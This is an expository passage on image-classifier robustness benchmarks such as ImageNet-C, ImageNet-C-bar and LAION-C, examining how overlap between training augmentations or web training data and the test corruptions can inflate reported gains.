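Noise is a harder case, because adding random values to pixels is one of the simplest augmentations and three of the 15 test corruptions are noise. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to a randomly placed square of each training image. Noise over the whole image tends to make a network more robust but less accurate on clean images, and limiting the noise to a square was meant to prevent this loss of accuracy. For ResNet-50, the method lowered the mCE from 75.3% to 71.4%.

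Because the test set includes Gaussian noise, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues also reported the average error without the three noise types. It fell by less, from 76.3% to 73.6%. On a version of 12 corruptions without the extra compression ImageNet-C applies when storing its images, errors relative to the standard network fell by 12.8% overall but by only 3.1% with noise left out. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from corruptions closely related to the noise used in training.

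To avoid overfitting to the benchmark, the team chose the size of the square and the strength of the noise by measuring robustness to Gaussian noise. But Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's corruptions, so they still tuned the method to part of the test.

When Hendrycks and colleagues compared the method with AugMix, they replaced its Gaussian noise with uniform noise and called the result Patch Uniform. It reached an mCE of 74.3%, compared with 80.6% for standard training. The replacement complied with the protocol, which explicitly permits uniform noise. Yet corruption error fell by 12 points on each of the three noise types and by an average of about 5 points on the other twelve corruptions, as one would expect if uniform noise were a close substitute for the noise in the test.

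### Noise training and the charge of overfitting

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, went further and trained openly on noise. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on batches that were half clean and half noisy. One version used Gaussian noise at the five strengths found in ImageNet-C, and another used Gaussian noise at a single, stronger setting. A third used speckle noise, which appears only in the benchmark's validation set.

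They also developed *adversarial noise training*. A small second network learns to generate noise that confuses the classifier as much as possible, while the classifier learns to withstand it. The basic version generates noise independently at each pixel. An extended version lets the noise at nearby pixels vary together, which produces small clumps that look somewhat like snow.

The table shows how often each network's first answer was correct. The noise column gives the average of Rusak and colleagues' figures for the three noise types, and the last column covers the other twelve corruptions.

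| Training | All 15 corruptions | Noise | Other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 27% | 42.3% |
| Speckle noise | 46.4% | 54% | 44.5% |
| Gaussian noise, benchmark's strengths | 49.2% | 65% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, one strength | 49.4% | 58% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 51.1% | 65% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial noise, clumped | 50.4% | 64% | 47.0% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 40% | 50.4% |

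Training on Gaussian noise, one of the test's own corruptions, beats AugMix on the overall score, but AugMix leads by more than five points on the twelve corruptions that are not noise. The ranking therefore depends on whether the average includes the corruptions used in one method's training, which is the distortion the protocol was meant to prevent.

Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets whenever training had included a test corruption, and acknowledged that training with Gaussian noise or the basic adversarial noise overfits to the noise family. To show that this did not explain the whole result, they also reported accuracy on corruptions other than noise, which rose from 42.3% to 47.7% with basic adversarial noise. Overfitting to noise cannot easily produce a gain on pixelation or frosted glass, so their defence is sound for this improvement of about five points. But noise supplies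 well over half of the gain in the overall score, and some other corruptions did not benefit. Accuracy on fog, for example, fell from 46% to 44%.

Their treatment of the clumped noise is less convincing. They left that score out of brackets because they considered the noise different enough from the test noise to avoid overfitting. But the network scored almost the same as with the basic version, at 64% against 65% on noise and 47.0% against 47.7% elsewhere. If the basic version overfits, these figures give little reason to think that the clumped version doesn't. The speckle result has no brackets either, since speckle noise is not one of the 15. But training on it doubled accuracy on the three test noises and added only about two points on everything else.

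The choice of noise strength is another weak point, because it can let the test influence the method even when the training noise is fully disclosed. Rusak and colleagues compared models trained at several strengths by their accuracy on ImageNet-C and carried forward those that did best overall.

Geirhos and colleagues had found that training on one type of noise did not help with another, but Rusak and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise helped with blur and compression. They attribute the difference mainly to the strength of the noise. They think very strong noise makes a network overfit to that noise, while very weak noise leaves the pictures too close to clean ones. An intermediate strength transfers best. If they are right, the same distortion can be useful for training at one strength and not at another, so a list of permitted and discouraged distortions is a poor guide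 to what a network will learn from them.

### Different names for similar operations

The protocol and the AugMix exclusions both go by name, so an operation is acceptable if it is not among the 15 corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out a problem with posterize, an operation that AugMix kept. It reduces the number of distinct shades in a picture, and the result can look much like damage from JPEG compression, which is in the test. The similarity does not seem to have inflated AugMix's result by much, since its corruption error on JPEG fell by 11 points, slightly less than its average improvement. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues met the same problem when they combined their method with AutoAugment. They removed AutoAugment's contrast and colour operations but called the process "imperfect", because some of the many remaining operations might still be related to the corruptions.

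The clearest example is the protocol's own distinction between Gaussian noise, which is in the test, and uniform noise, which it permits as an alternative. Rusak and colleagues measured how much noise of each kind they had to add to a typical picture before a network got it wrong. For the standard network, the figures were 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise. Training on Gaussian noise alone raised them to 74.8 and 74.9, so it protected the network equally well against both. A likely reason is that a network's filters add up many neighbouring pixels, and sums of many independent random values come out much the same whether the values are Gaussian or uniform.

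Appearance is also an unreliable guide to whether two distortions overlap. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise look alike to people, but in experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, training on one gave almost no protection against the other. A rule against overlap would therefore have to compare distortions by their effect on a network rather than by name or appearance.

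## Do the gains survive when the test corruptions change?

Mintun and colleagues compared distortions by their effect on a network. They used this to test whether an augmentation helps most with the corruptions it resembles, and then to build a benchmark as different from ImageNet-C as they could make it.

They began with a small experiment on CIFAR-10, training several networks with one basic operation each, such as a sideways shift or a change of colour. For each picture, they applied the operation several times at random and overlaid the results, as AugMix does. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which was not used in training. The networks trained on geometric operations did clearly better than one trained on clean pictures, but those trained on colour operations did not. This would be expected if overlaying shifted copies of a picture has a similar effect to motion blur.

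### Measuring how alike two distortions are

The last hidden layer of a classifier, just before the layer that produces the label, turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. Write f̂(x) for the features of picture x. Mintun and colleagues describe a transformation t by the average change it makes to them:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)].

Averaging over many pictures removes most of the influence of their content and leaves the effect of the transformation. Two transformations are close if the straight-line distance between their values of f is small. The network that supplies the features is trained with only the default augmentation, so its features don't depend on the methods under study.

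An augmentation method produces many different transformations, and a corruption also varies from one picture to the next. The obvious way to compare them is to take the distance between their means:

‖mean of f(a) − mean of f(c)‖,

where a stands for the augmentations and c for the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues propose the *minimal sample distance* instead. It is the distance from the average corruption to the closest of a large sample of augmentations:

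minimum over sampled a of ‖f(a) − mean of f(c)‖.

Suppose, to simplify, that f is a single number, 10 for blur and −10 for noise. An augmentation method produces something blur-like (9) half the time and noise-like (−9) the other half. Its mean is 0, which is 10 away from both corruptions, but its minimal sample distance to each is 1.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise to find out which measure tracks a network's errors. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between means grew linearly, but the error and the minimal sample distance both stayed low until that share was almost zero. They think the error stayed low because networks can memorise rare examples. If so, an augmentation method can prepare a network for a corruption even if the method rarely imitates it.

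### Does likeness predict error?

In the main test, Mintun and colleagues trained networks with every combination of nine basic operations, five geometric and four affecting colour. This gave 2⁹ = 512 combinations, counting the empty set. For each corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they calculated the rank correlation between the minimal sample distance to the corruption and the error on it. A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities put the combinations in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), and low for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). The team suggests that the correlation is low for brightness because brightness is a single property that already varies a lot between ordinary pictures, so the features may represent it badly. Features from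 a different network gave similar results.

Two further results count against the idea that these correlations merely reflect the number of operations in a combination. Having more operations makes a combination more likely to come close to any given corruption, and may also make it better training in general. But adding sideways shifts brought a combination much closer to motion blur and hardly any closer to impulse noise. Adding solarize, an operation that inverts bright pixels, did the reverse.

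The other result comes from an experiment with AugMix. The team drew 100,000 transformations from it, ranked them by closeness to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and trained networks on small fixed subsets. About 1,000 random transformations were enough to match ordinary AugMix training. About 100 of the closest did roughly one point better, while the most distant ones did about five points worse. The variety of operations is unlikely to explain the difference, because all of these transformations came from the same program. However, the most distant ones may also have damaged the pictures more.

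Published methods followed the same pattern. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions, as expected, but also to frosted-glass blur, which resembles noise because it scrambles neighbouring pixels. AutoAugment was close to contrast and defocus blur. However, its distance from fog did not predict its error on fog.

### Choosing corruptions unlike those of ImageNet-C

If much of the success on ImageNet-C comes from similarity between the training augmentations and the test corruptions, the gains should shrink on a benchmark whose corruptions are unlike those augmentations. Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, and gave each one ten severities at which people could still recognise the pictures.

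They assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions each, and required a network with standard training to have an average error on each benchmark within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. Without this requirement, choosing the most distant corruptions would have favoured the hardest ones at their highest severities, because stronger distortions tend to lie farther away, and any method would have looked worse on them. For each candidate, they measured how far its corruptions lay from their nearest neighbours in ImageNet-C, using the distance between means because they were comparing one corruption with another. They repeated the procedure several times and kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance.

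The resulting ImageNet-C-bar contains patterned noise, such as concentric waves and a single repeating wave, as well as checkerboards, sparkles and distortions like those seen through rippling water. CIFAR-10-C-bar shares some of these and adds others, including lines drawn across the picture and circular motion blur. The team fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation performed, so they did not pick corruptions to make a particular augmentation look bad.

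### How much of each gain survived

The table gives average error rates in per cent. Unlike the mCE, these are not divided by AlexNet's errors. A gain is the reduction in error compared with standard training. Stylized-ImageNet repaints training photographs in the styles of artworks. DeepAugment passes the photographs through an image-processing network while randomly altering the network's internal computations.

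| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Adversarial noise, clumped | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
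| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian are practically tied on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian is more than four points worse than AugMix and falls behind every other augmentation in the table. ImageNet-C results alone would have given no reason to prefer AugMix. The comparison is less exact for the last three rows, because Mintun and colleagues took those networks from the original papers, which used different training settings.

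Each method kept more of its gain on the CIFAR-10 benchmarks. AugMix reduced the error by 15.9 points on the old corruptions and 11.1 on the new ones, so it kept 70% of its gain. Patch Gaussian kept 33%, and AutoAugment kept 80%.

To check whether the new benchmark was still harder in some way that the matching missed, Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation, such as their architecture or a much larger training set. A network pretrained on Instagram photographs did slightly worse on the new corruptions (39.2% error against 38.1%), another showed almost no change, and the other three did better by two to three and a half points. Only the methods built on augmentation did consistently worse, which supports overlap as the explanation.

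How much of each gain survives depends heavily on a few corruptions. AugMix cut the error on blue noise sample from 68.6% to 43.2%, which accounts for almost half of its average gain on ImageNet-C-bar. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this corruption is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and that its large measured distance may reflect a flaw in their measure. Without blue noise sample and the checkerboard, the error is 57.4% for standard training, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix. That leaves AugMix with a gain of 3.1 points, about a third of its gain on ImageNet-C, and Patch Gaussian with almost none. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on the single repeating wave but by only about two on inverse sparkles, so the average gain over ten corruptions is a poor guide to the gain on a new one.

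### Why variety helps

The methods that kept most of their gains use many different operations. Mintun and colleagues explain this with the minimal sample distance. They argue that varied methods produce examples near more corruptions, so they are more likely to come near one that nobody had in mind. The mixing experiment suggests that these near examples can be rare and still help. The AugMix experiment suggests that adding unrelated operations does little harm, since training on only the closest transformations gained only one point.

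This is why they remain hopeful about augmentation despite their results. Training on a simple operation can protect a network against more complicated corruptions that resemble it, and AugMix and DeepAugment still beat standard training on corruptions chosen to be unlike the old ones. But they advise evaluating such methods on a separate set of dissimilar corruptions, which is one of the tests for telling knowledge from leakage.

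### Measuring overlap by training

The minimal sample distance relies on one network's features as a stand-in for what other networks will learn. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure the effect of training directly. They take two corruptions, c₁ and c₂, and train three identical networks: m₁ on pictures of which half have corruption c₁, m₂ likewise with c₂, and s on clean pictures only. The robustness R(c, m) of network m to corruption c is its accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The *overlapping score* is

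½ × { [R(c₂, m₁) − R(c₂, s)] ÷ [R(c₂, m₂) − R(c₂, s)] + [R(c₁, m₂) − R(c₁, s)] ÷ [R(c₁, m₁) − R(c₁, s)] },

or zero if this comes out negative. Each fraction gives the benefit of training on the other corruption as a share of the benefit of training on the tested corruption itself. Suppose training on noise raises robustness to noise from 0.4 to 0.8, and training on blur raises it to 0.6. The first fraction is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. If the fraction for blur is 0.25, the overlapping score is 0.375. Identical corruptions score 1.

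Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The three noises overlapped strongly. Blurs, noises, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which damage texture, also overlapped significantly. The researchers call the benchmark unbalanced because it counts a method's ability to protect texture many times and its ability to handle changes in brightness only once. They tested this idea on four published methods. The first column of figures gives the mean corruption error on the noises, blurs and pixelation, and the second gives it on the other seven corruptions.

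| Training | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Adversarial noise, clumped | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods improved more on the overlapping group. The last two columns show corruptions that Laugros and colleagues added because they did not overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. One paints over the edges of the picture, and the other covers a square inside it. Three of the four methods made the network worse on both, so the ordinary network would have done better than those three on a camera with a sticker or mud on its lens. DeepAugment has the lowest error of the four on ImageNet-C overall and the highest on these two corruptions. AugMix did no harm, perhaps because it shifts and rotates pictures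 during training, which leaves blank margins.

The overlapping score is more direct than the minimal sample distance but takes more computation, since each new corruption requires training another network. Training for the 15 corruptions and two network designs took two weeks on one graphics processor.

### Coarse and fine detail

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) had already offered a physical explanation for why some corruptions go together. A *Fourier transform* expresses a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad, gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Most of the energy in natural photographs is at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more fine detail than a photograph does. Fog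 and loss of contrast mainly alter low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues proposed that training on noise teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on coarse structure. On CIFAR-10-C, training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 92% and on frosted-glass blur from 57% to 80%, but lowered it on contrast from 82% to 57% and on fog from 90% to 72%. To test their explanation, they added one wave pattern at a time to the pictures, always with the same total strength. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies, but more than the ordinary one at the very lowest.

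Training on low-frequency noise can make a network less accurate on fog, even though fog is also concentrated at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and its accuracy on fog fell from 96% to 91% at the mildest severity and from 74% to 46% at the worst. They suspect that a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones, where photographs hold most of their information. Fog also has a structure that random noise lacks, even when the two match frequency by frequency. So for fog, neither frequency nor the minimal sample distance reliably predicts which training will help.

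Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all the available corruptions except the one they tested. Accuracy rose from 54% to 90% on impulse noise and from 57% to 85% on frosted-glass blur, but by less than one point on fog, and it fell slightly on brightness. The noise and blur corruptions, which gained most, resemble others in the benchmark. AutoAugment's gains were more even. With its brightness and contrast operations removed, it improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, though its designers had tuned it only for clean pictures. Yin and colleagues still warned researchers not to overfit to a set of held-out corruptions, and expected that benchmarks would have to change as methods improved.

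### Do the gains carry over to real photographs?

ImageNet-C-bar is as artificial as ImageNet-C, and users care about real photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Their natural shifts use unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs gathered in the same way as the original test set; ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied scenes; and video frames.

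More accurate models usually do better on any new test, so Taori and colleagues first remove this effect. They fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the standard one, using 78 models without any special robustness training. The *effective robustness* of a model f is then

ρ(f) = accuracy on shifted test − β(accuracy on standard test).

If models with 80% standard accuracy typically reach 68% on the shifted test, one that reaches 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points. The curve fitted the natural shifts very well, explaining almost all the variation between models on ImageNetV2. Most models trained specifically for robustness fell on or near the curve. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, and even these gained only one or two points on ImageNetV2-style dataset shifts. Taori and colleagues concluded that there is "often little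 to no transfer" from synthetic to natural robustness.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and compared errors on them with errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs.

| Training | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
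| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

Methods that helped with simulated blur also helped with real blur, and their ranking was similar, but the gains were smaller. AugMix gained 11 points on simulated blur and 4.3 on real blur, and the combined method gained 20 and 7. With only 1,000 photographs, each figure for real blur has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

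The second test, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The combined method cut the error there from 63.9% to 53.2%. Its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%, so better standard accuracy cannot explain the gain.

Augmentation helped little on other shifts. A network trained to classify North American shopfronts had an error of 27% on North American images and 57% on French ones. AugMix lowered the French error by only 1.3 points, and DeepAugment raised it. On photographs of clothing with a changed viewpoint, size or zoom, improvements mostly matched those on the ordinary test. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that augmentation helps with shifts in texture and local image statistics but not with geographic ones.

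The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. French shopfronts differ from American ones in their architecture, and training on blurred or recoloured American shopfronts doesn't teach a network about that difference. Hendrycks and colleagues showed that gains on simulated corruptions can transfer to real ones. But they called their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong because the gains on real blur were well under half those on simulated blur.

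Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity also explains this disagreement, with gains carrying over only to real shifts that resemble the synthetic corruptions. The blur and shopfront results fit this explanation, but Mintun and colleagues did not test it. Their measure compares clean and distorted versions of the same picture, so it would need adapting for photographs that were blurry when taken, which have no clean version.

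*Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), a second paper by the team behind the overlapping score, offers some indirect support. It sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their overlaps, built thousands of small benchmarks, and checked, over 21 models, how closely the accuracy lost on each benchmark tracked the accuracy lost on five natural datasets. Benchmarks of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the natural datasets when the corruptions came from two categories, and 0.72 when one came from each category. With three corruptions from each category, the correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the better of ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P. On ImageNetV2, however, both of the older benchmarks did better. Variety thus seems to improve a test as well as a training method, though modestly.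 These correlations use the raw loss of accuracy, so they do not contradict the weak link that Taori and colleagues found after correcting for standard accuracy.

### Later methods on both benchmarks

Researchers now sometimes report both benchmarks. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained on real and computer-generated pictures, repainted some of them in the styles of paintings, and added TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen operation to each picture. They also tested older methods with the same network. The table shows accuracy gains over standard training, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

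| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 15.0 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 3.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 15.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| Random Erasing | 1.3 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 3.1 | 9.8 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Siedel and colleagues' method | 19.8 | 15.6 | 24.6 | 13.7 |

AugMix kept 80% of its gain on CIFAR-10 but only about a quarter on TinyImageNet, so the share that survives depends on the dataset as well as the method. Random Erasing, which blanks out rectangles, and the combination of Mixup with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another, gained far more on CIFAR-10-C-bar than on CIFAR-10-C. This may reflect overlap with the new benchmark rather than good generalisation, because CIFAR-10-C-bar includes checkerboards and lines that cover parts of the picture. A gain on ImageNet-C-bar or related benchmarks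 therefore needs the same scrutiny as a gain on ImageNet-C.

*Suppress and Diversify* changes the filters in the network's first stage early in training. It keeps the half whose responses change least when a picture is corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped and rearranged copies of that half. For a ResNet-50, this lowered the mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. Adding it to AugMix lowered the mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raised it by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. With VGG19, the gain was larger on ImageNet-C-bar (3.5 points) than on ImageNet-C (1.9). In the same comparison, AugMix by itself gained slightly more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, the opposite of what Mintun and colleagues found.

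Other researchers tune on one benchmark and test on the other. *Uniformity First* (2025) presents a method for adapting CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, while it is in use. The researchers chose most of the method's settings on four of ImageNet-C's corruptions and kept them for all the others, including those in ImageNet-C-bar. ImageNet-C-bar is therefore a fairer test of the method than ImageNet-C.

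*Suppress and Diversify* also reports results for real bad weather. The task is to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and the score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. On scenes with simulated corruptions, the method improved six network designs by an average of about 4 points. On real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, the same designs improved by an average of less than 1 point, and two got slightly worse. The design that gained the most under simulated corruptions (6.3 points) lost 0.2 points in real conditions.

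## What if the training data already covers what the test measures?

The overlap described so far came from augmentations that developers chose, but a model trained on pictures from the web can acquire it without anyone choosing it. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, contains many that are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched it for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures resembling the corruptions in all four of ImageNet-C's families.

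A team that trains on LAION and tests on ImageNet-C therefore goes against Hendrycks and Dietterich's advice not to train on the test corruptions, even if it never blurs an image itself. The team also can't fully disclose what its network was trained on, because nobody has looked through all 400 million images. A good score may be due largely to training on blurred images.

Most research on this question concerns CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, trained so that their outputs are similar when a picture and a caption match. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. CLIP did far better than networks trained on ImageNet at recognising drawings, paintings and other unusual versions of familiar objects.

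### Removing near matches from CLIP's training data

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP owed this success to training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures. They measured resemblance by the cosine similarity of two pictures' CLIP features, which has a maximum of 1. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, CLIP was more accurate on sketches that more closely resembled a training picture. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest training picture had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate in the training data.

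That correlation might arise because common objects are both easy to recognise and frequent on the web. The researchers therefore removed similar pictures and trained CLIP again from scratch. To decide how many to remove, they used ImageNet as a yardstick, since everyone agrees that sketches are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet photographs. For each test picture t, they found its similarity to the closest ImageNet training picture, s_t, and deleted every LAION picture x with

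similarity(t, x) > s_t.

The researchers began with about 200 million deduplicated LAION pictures and added ImageNet's training set. They then removed every LAION picture that was more similar to a test image than the closest ImageNet photograph was. If the closest ImageNet photograph to a drawing of a terrier had a similarity of 0.6, for instance, they removed every LAION picture whose similarity to that drawing was above 0.6. The remaining pictures are no closer to the test set than ImageNet is, but there are still more than a hundred times as many of them.

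| Removed because of likeness to | Pictures removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Six test sets together | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would get about 14% of the sketches right. Removing the near matches reduced CLIP's lead over such a network from about 36 points to about 31. The researchers concluded that near matches explain only a small part of CLIP's success, and that the size and variety of its training data probably explain more.

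### Removing a whole style

They also pointed out a limitation of their experiment. Deleting the drawings that resemble a test drawing of a dog leaves drawings of cats and chairs in the training set, and CLIP may learn from those how drawings in general depict objects. At the time they saw no good way to remove every drawing, because that would require a classifier that reliably recognises drawings.

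A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They distinguish *sample contamination*, where the training data contain copies or near-copies of test pictures, from *domain contamination*, where the training data contain other pictures in the same style. They hand-labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures as natural, rendition (a drawing, painting or graphic with simplified textures) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on most of them. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that 98% of the pictures assigned to a style belonged to it. At least 7.9% of the LAION pictures were renditions. In the set left after the 2023 removal, at least 6.4% still were.

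They then collected 57 million natural pictures, trained CLIP on those alone, and compared it with CLIP trained on other sets of the same size. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed pictures in the wrong style.

| 57 million training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
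| Random LAION pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on natural pictures. The middle row shows that the missing renditions caused this loss. The strict thresholds had also excluded tens of millions of ambiguous pictures, such as collages and images full of text, but the mixed set excludes them too, and training on it gives the same accuracy on renditions as training on random LAION pictures.

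The later result overturns the main conclusion of the earlier one, at least for renditions. Accuracy on renditions depends heavily on training pictures in the same style, and very little on near-copies of the test pictures. This fits the experiments of Mintun and colleagues, in which augmentations that only resembled a corruption gave much of the benefit. CLIP still shows some generalisation, since it recognises 18% of renditions when trained on natural pictures, and it needs fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them when it has seen more natural pictures.

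Neither experiment tested blur or noise. The 2024 team expects its findings to hold for other kinds of shift, but expects some to be hard to define well enough to train a classifier. Corruptions are probably among them, since almost every photograph on the web has some blur and some compression, and any cut-off would be arbitrary. The training sets were also smaller than those of commercial models, but the loss does not seem to shrink with scale. Across sizes from 4 to 57 million pictures, CLIP trained on natural pictures consistently reached about 40% of the rendition accuracy of CLIP trained on random pictures.

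A model can also see a kind of picture in training and still learn little from it. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP models that had been trained further on labelled pictures in some styles and then tested on a new style. The similarity between a test picture and its closest match in LAION only weakly predicted whether the final model classified it correctly. How closely the original CLIP had matched the picture to its correct label predicted this much better, with accuracy ranging from almost zero for poor matches to almost 100% for good ones. This relationship is partly built in, because CLIP classifies a picture by comparing how closely it matches each label. But it also means that further training rarely helped the model classify pictures that the original CLIP had failed to learn.

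### Six distortions made to be unfamiliar

Retraining CLIP to answer each question about exposure is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it for a model whose training data are secret. Li and colleagues instead built a new benchmark, LAION-C, with six distortions designed to be rare even on the web, each at five intensities.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with another picture of similar colour |
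| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other pictures |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid |

The LAION-C paper applies the benchmark's corruptions to ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, and tests 58 models. Its evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C includes two findings. A search found ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, and the same models do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C when both benchmarks use the same 16 classes.

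The last is a distance between sets of pictures, the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID). It summarises each set by the average μ of its pictures' features and by a matrix Σ that records how the features vary together. The distance between two sets is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

which is zero when both summaries agree. With features from a CLIP-trained network, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C about 40.

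The FID probably overstates the difference in novelty between the two benchmarks. Stronger distortions tend to raise the FID, and Li and colleagues, unlike Mintun and colleagues, did not match the benchmarks for difficulty. The FID also compares whole sets of images, so it can miss a few similar training examples that would be enough to prepare a network. LAION may well contain such examples, because Li and colleagues modelled their glitch effect on a program that was already public on the web, and artists have long made mosaics out of photographs.

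### Are the pictures still recognisable?

Models might fail on LAION-C because the distortions destroy the object. The Stickers distortion covers about 66% of the object at the lowest intensity and about 92% at the highest. To test this explanation, Li and colleagues took a large network that others had trained on two billion LAION pictures and on ImageNet, and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with LAION-C's distortions added.

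| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
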